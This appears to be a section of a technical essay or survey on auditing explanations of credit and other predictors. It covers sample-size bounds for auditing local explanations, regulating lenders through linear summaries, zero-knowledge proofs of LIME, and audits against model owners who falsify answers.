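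A small example shows why the auditor needs several people from the same region. Suppose each person belongs to one of many separate regions. In the first situation, every explanation is wrong for 10% of its region. In the second, one explanation in five is wrong for half of its region, and the rest are never wrong. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the explainability loss is zero in the first situation and 20% in the second. But an auditor who sees one person per region finds errors in 10% of regions either way. With two people per region, the auditor could tell the situations apart, because the explanation would be wrong for both people in 1% of regions in the first situation and 5% in the second. The proof uses situations that look identical until the auditor has on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ people from the same region.

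The theorem describes the worst case, so many predictors may be easier to audit. Its constants are also weak. With $p = 1/10{,}000$ and both tolerances at 0.015, the proof rules out only audits with fewer than 100 people. The bound matters when $p$ is extremely small.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an audit that works. It splits the sample in two and uses the people in one half to check the explanations given to the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, this requires about

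$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{p\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

people, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the two tolerances. This also grows as $1/p$, so small regions are the main obstacle. Passing the audit is only a necessary condition for trust, because an explanation can match the predictor and still mislead in some other way.

### One person in ten thousand

The following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose a neighbourhood contains one person in 10,000 and the explanation is a linear function of nine inputs, for which the effective neighbourhood size is ten. If the owner may have fitted the explanation to the same people the auditor sees, a perfect fit means nothing with fewer than ten. To expect ten people from that neighbourhood, the auditor needs a sample of

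$$10 \times 10{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

The chance of getting ten or more is then only about 54%, and raising it to 95% takes about 157,000 people. Ten people are also a weak test, because an explanation that is wrong for 10% of its neighbourhood would show no errors among ten independently drawn people about 35% of the time. The same sample can be used for many neighbourhoods, but a customers' association would still have to collect 100,000 letters.

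The sample size needed varies a lot between neighbourhoods. In the toxicity data used by Lee and colleagues, drawing ten neighbours on average would take a sample of about 1,300 for a neighbourhood of 59 among 7,831 molecules, and about 39,000 for a neighbourhood of two.

With more features, the numbers can become impossible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three concentric spheres with nearly equal radii. The predictor gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. They prove that at any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation whose region is a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features.

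| Features | Largest share an accurate explanation can cover | Sample needed to expect ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 810 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | about 197,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | about 11.6 billion |

The last sample is larger than the world's population, but the spheres are an artificial example. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that LIME and gradient-based explanations of images have the same problem, but they infer this from how the explanations look, without measuring any regions. They accept that auditing can work on tables with few features for Anchors, a method that looks for the largest box in which the prediction hardly changes. Their framework does not cover Shapley values.

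*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim et al., 2026) supports the negative result for constant explanations. To check such an explanation, the auditor has to estimate the average decision in its neighbourhood. The paper shows that the sample must grow with the size of the largest group of people in which nobody is in anyone else's neighbourhood and each person has a neighbour with the opposite decision. If the population consists of 10,000 separate neighbourhoods that each contain both decisions, this group has 10,000 people.

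Estimating these averages can be hard even for someone who knows the predictor completely. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with an income below 30,000, and a neighbourhood covers incomes from 25,000 to 35,000. The share of refusals in that neighbourhood depends on how many applicants are on each side of the cutoff, which cannot be worked out from the rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Bressan and colleagues' result suggests that they also need good data about the population.

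### Regulating a predictor through a summary

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator who moves first. The regulator chooses a few features and specifies the coefficients that a linear summary of the predictor on those features must have. The lender then chooses its preferred predictor among those that comply. The summary is a least-squares fit over the whole population, so the explanation is global, not local. The paper assumes that the regulator obtains the true summary and, in the main results, knows the data distribution.

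If the lender wants the smallest squared error, it chooses

$$\hat f(x) = x_S^\top \beta^P + r^A(x)$$

The first term contains the features in the summary, with the regulator's coefficients $\beta^P$. The second is the lender's ideal predictor minus that predictor's linear summary. So the lender complies exactly on the part the regulator measures and follows its own ideal predictor on the rest.

Take two independent yes-or-no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of applicants have a clean repayment record ($x_1$), and 30% have a home-equity credit line ($x_2$). The lender's ideal score is

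$$4(x_1 - 0.5) + 4(x_2 - 0.3) + 4(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.3)$$

The regulator thinks a credit line is less reassuring and would replace the second 4 with 1. Blattner and colleagues use the same kind of example, but the numbers here are new. Each loss is the average squared distance from that party's ideal score.

| Rule | Regulator's loss | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 0 |
| The score may use only $x_1$, linearly | 1.05 | 4.20 |
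| Any score, with a summary on $x_1$ | 1.89 | 0 |
| Any score, with a summary on $x_2$ | 0 | 1.89 |

A summary on $x_1$ achieves nothing, because the lender and the regulator already agree about that feature. A regulator who wanted the most informative single-feature summary would still choose it, since $x_1$ accounts for more of the variation in the lender's score. The summary on $x_2$ describes the score less well overall but removes the whole conflict. Blattner and colleagues call the first kind of explainer "agnostic" and the second "targeted", and prove that the best explainer for the regulator is the one that best captures the difference between the two sides' ideals.

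The example also shows when a ban on complex predictors makes sense. Let $f^A$ and $f^P$ be the ideals of the lender and the regulator, $S_1$ the features in the summary and $S_2$ the features allowed in a simple predictor. The regulator does better by allowing a complex predictor if and only if

$$\min_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[(f^A - f^P - x_{S_1}^\top\beta)^2\big] < \min_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[(f^P - x_{S_2}^\top\beta)^2\big]$$

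The left side is the conflict the summary doesn't capture, and the right side is the accuracy the regulator gives up by requiring a simple predictor. With the summary on $x_1$, the left side is 1.89 and the right side is 1.05, so the ban is better. With the summary on $x_2$, the left side is zero and the ban is inefficient. A ban is also counterproductive if the two parties agree on the right prediction for every person but care about different groups of people, because a flexible predictor can satisfy both parties without trading one group's accuracy against the other's, as a simple one must.

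Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files with 518 variables, and each summary used five variables. The regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other applicants. To calculate the approval gap, the researchers assumed that the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

| Predictor | Approval gap, percentage points | Gap in average score | Squared error |
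|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.55 | 0.101 | 0.0934 |
| Five-variable linear, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.062 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable linear, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.035 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.87 | 0.046 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.1031 |
| Complex, regulator's ideal | −2.33 | 0.009 | 0.1077 |

The targeted summary nearly eliminates the approval gap, and the predictor stays more accurate than either linear model. The targeted summary's advantage over the agnostic one is smaller when measured by average scores. The agnostic summary achieves about 60% of the reduction the regulator would ideally want and the targeted one about 67%, so most of the benefit comes from constraining the complex predictor with either summary.

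In a second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession, to which the lender gave 20% of the weight. Blattner and colleagues say that both sides prefer a constrained complex predictor to any simple one, but their figures support this for the lender only if the regulator controls the simple one. Under the lender's weights, the average error is 0.131 for the complex predictor with the targeted summary, 0.142 for the regulator's linear model, and 0.123 for a linear model chosen by the lender.

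### Should an examiner ignore the explanations?

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the predictor should ignore the owner's explanations and test the decisions directly. To look for discrimination, for example, the examiner could compare approval rates between groups on its own dataset. They object to explanations that the owner controls, but accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and carries them out. Their objection doesn't seem to apply to the model of Blattner and colleagues, in which the regulator relies on explanations but chooses the summary and learns its true value.

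*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to restrict that control. The owner first publishes a *commitment*, a string that fixes the predictor's weights without revealing them. With each decision, the owner supplies a LIME explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the owner ran LIME correctly on the committed predictor, also without revealing the weights. The owner and the customer each contribute a random number to the sampling of neighbours, so the owner cannot select favourable ones. For neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

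With this check, customers don't have to pool their letters to look for inconsistencies, and the owner can't use one predictor for decisions and another for explanations. But it guarantees only that LIME ran as specified, so the linear explanations that missed about 70% of a predictor's behaviour on California Housing would also pass. The owner can still choose a convenient predictor before committing to it.

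Direct tests, however, depend on honest answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to audit small classifiers with five inputs. In one task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no decisions could not detect this with any amount of data or computation, and their AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing. On average, seeing the raw score raised AUC by 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05.

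Internal access mattered much less for estimating the difference in average predictions between two groups. It reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was large enough. This result supports testing decisions directly for fairness, but only if the auditor has another way to check that the answers are genuine. The simulated auditors also learned from thousands of examples labelled as honest or false, which a real auditor would rarely have.

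An auditor could compare the owner's answers with those of predictors it considers plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that this fails if the owner knows which predictors those are. If one of them is fair, the owner can present it and appear both fair and honest. Auditors therefore need to keep some of their knowledge private. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) also restricts what the owner knows, by letting the auditor query obliviously. An owner who wants to hide unfairness must then falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely.

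### Which guarantees survive

The equilibria of Lee and colleagues depend on the penalty in the predictor's objective. An owner who gains nothing from a predictor that is easy to explain would set the penalty's weight $\lambda$ to zero, so the predictor would be trained as usual and explanations fitted afterwards. An outside rule would then have to replace the penalty. The uniform constraint suits such a rule because an auditor can check its limit on each neighbourhood without knowing how the owner trained the predictor.

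But measuring agreement constrains the predictor only at the inputs checked. An audit that used only whole numbers would miss how the earlier predictor $t + \sin(2\pi t)$ bends between them. The lender in the regulation model is similarly unconstrained in the part of its score that the summary leaves out. Low discrepancy also doesn't make decisions acceptable. A linear score that marks down everyone in one postcode has no discrepancy from linear explainers, though an accurate explanation would at least show the weight on the postcode.

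The auditor can still get a statistical guarantee by choosing the queries. Suppose the owner commits to a predictor and the auditor then draws 300 people at random. For each person, the auditor generates 50 neighbours, queries the predictor on them and fits the best linear function itself. If none of the 300 neighbourhoods exceeds the margin $\delta$, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of neighbourhoods in the population do, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. This takes 15,000 queries, compared with 100,000 people in the passive audit.

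The guarantee applies to the discrepancy measured on 50 generated neighbours, which may not resemble real applicants. It also requires the committed predictor's true outputs and some proof that the owner uses that same predictor to decide on loans.
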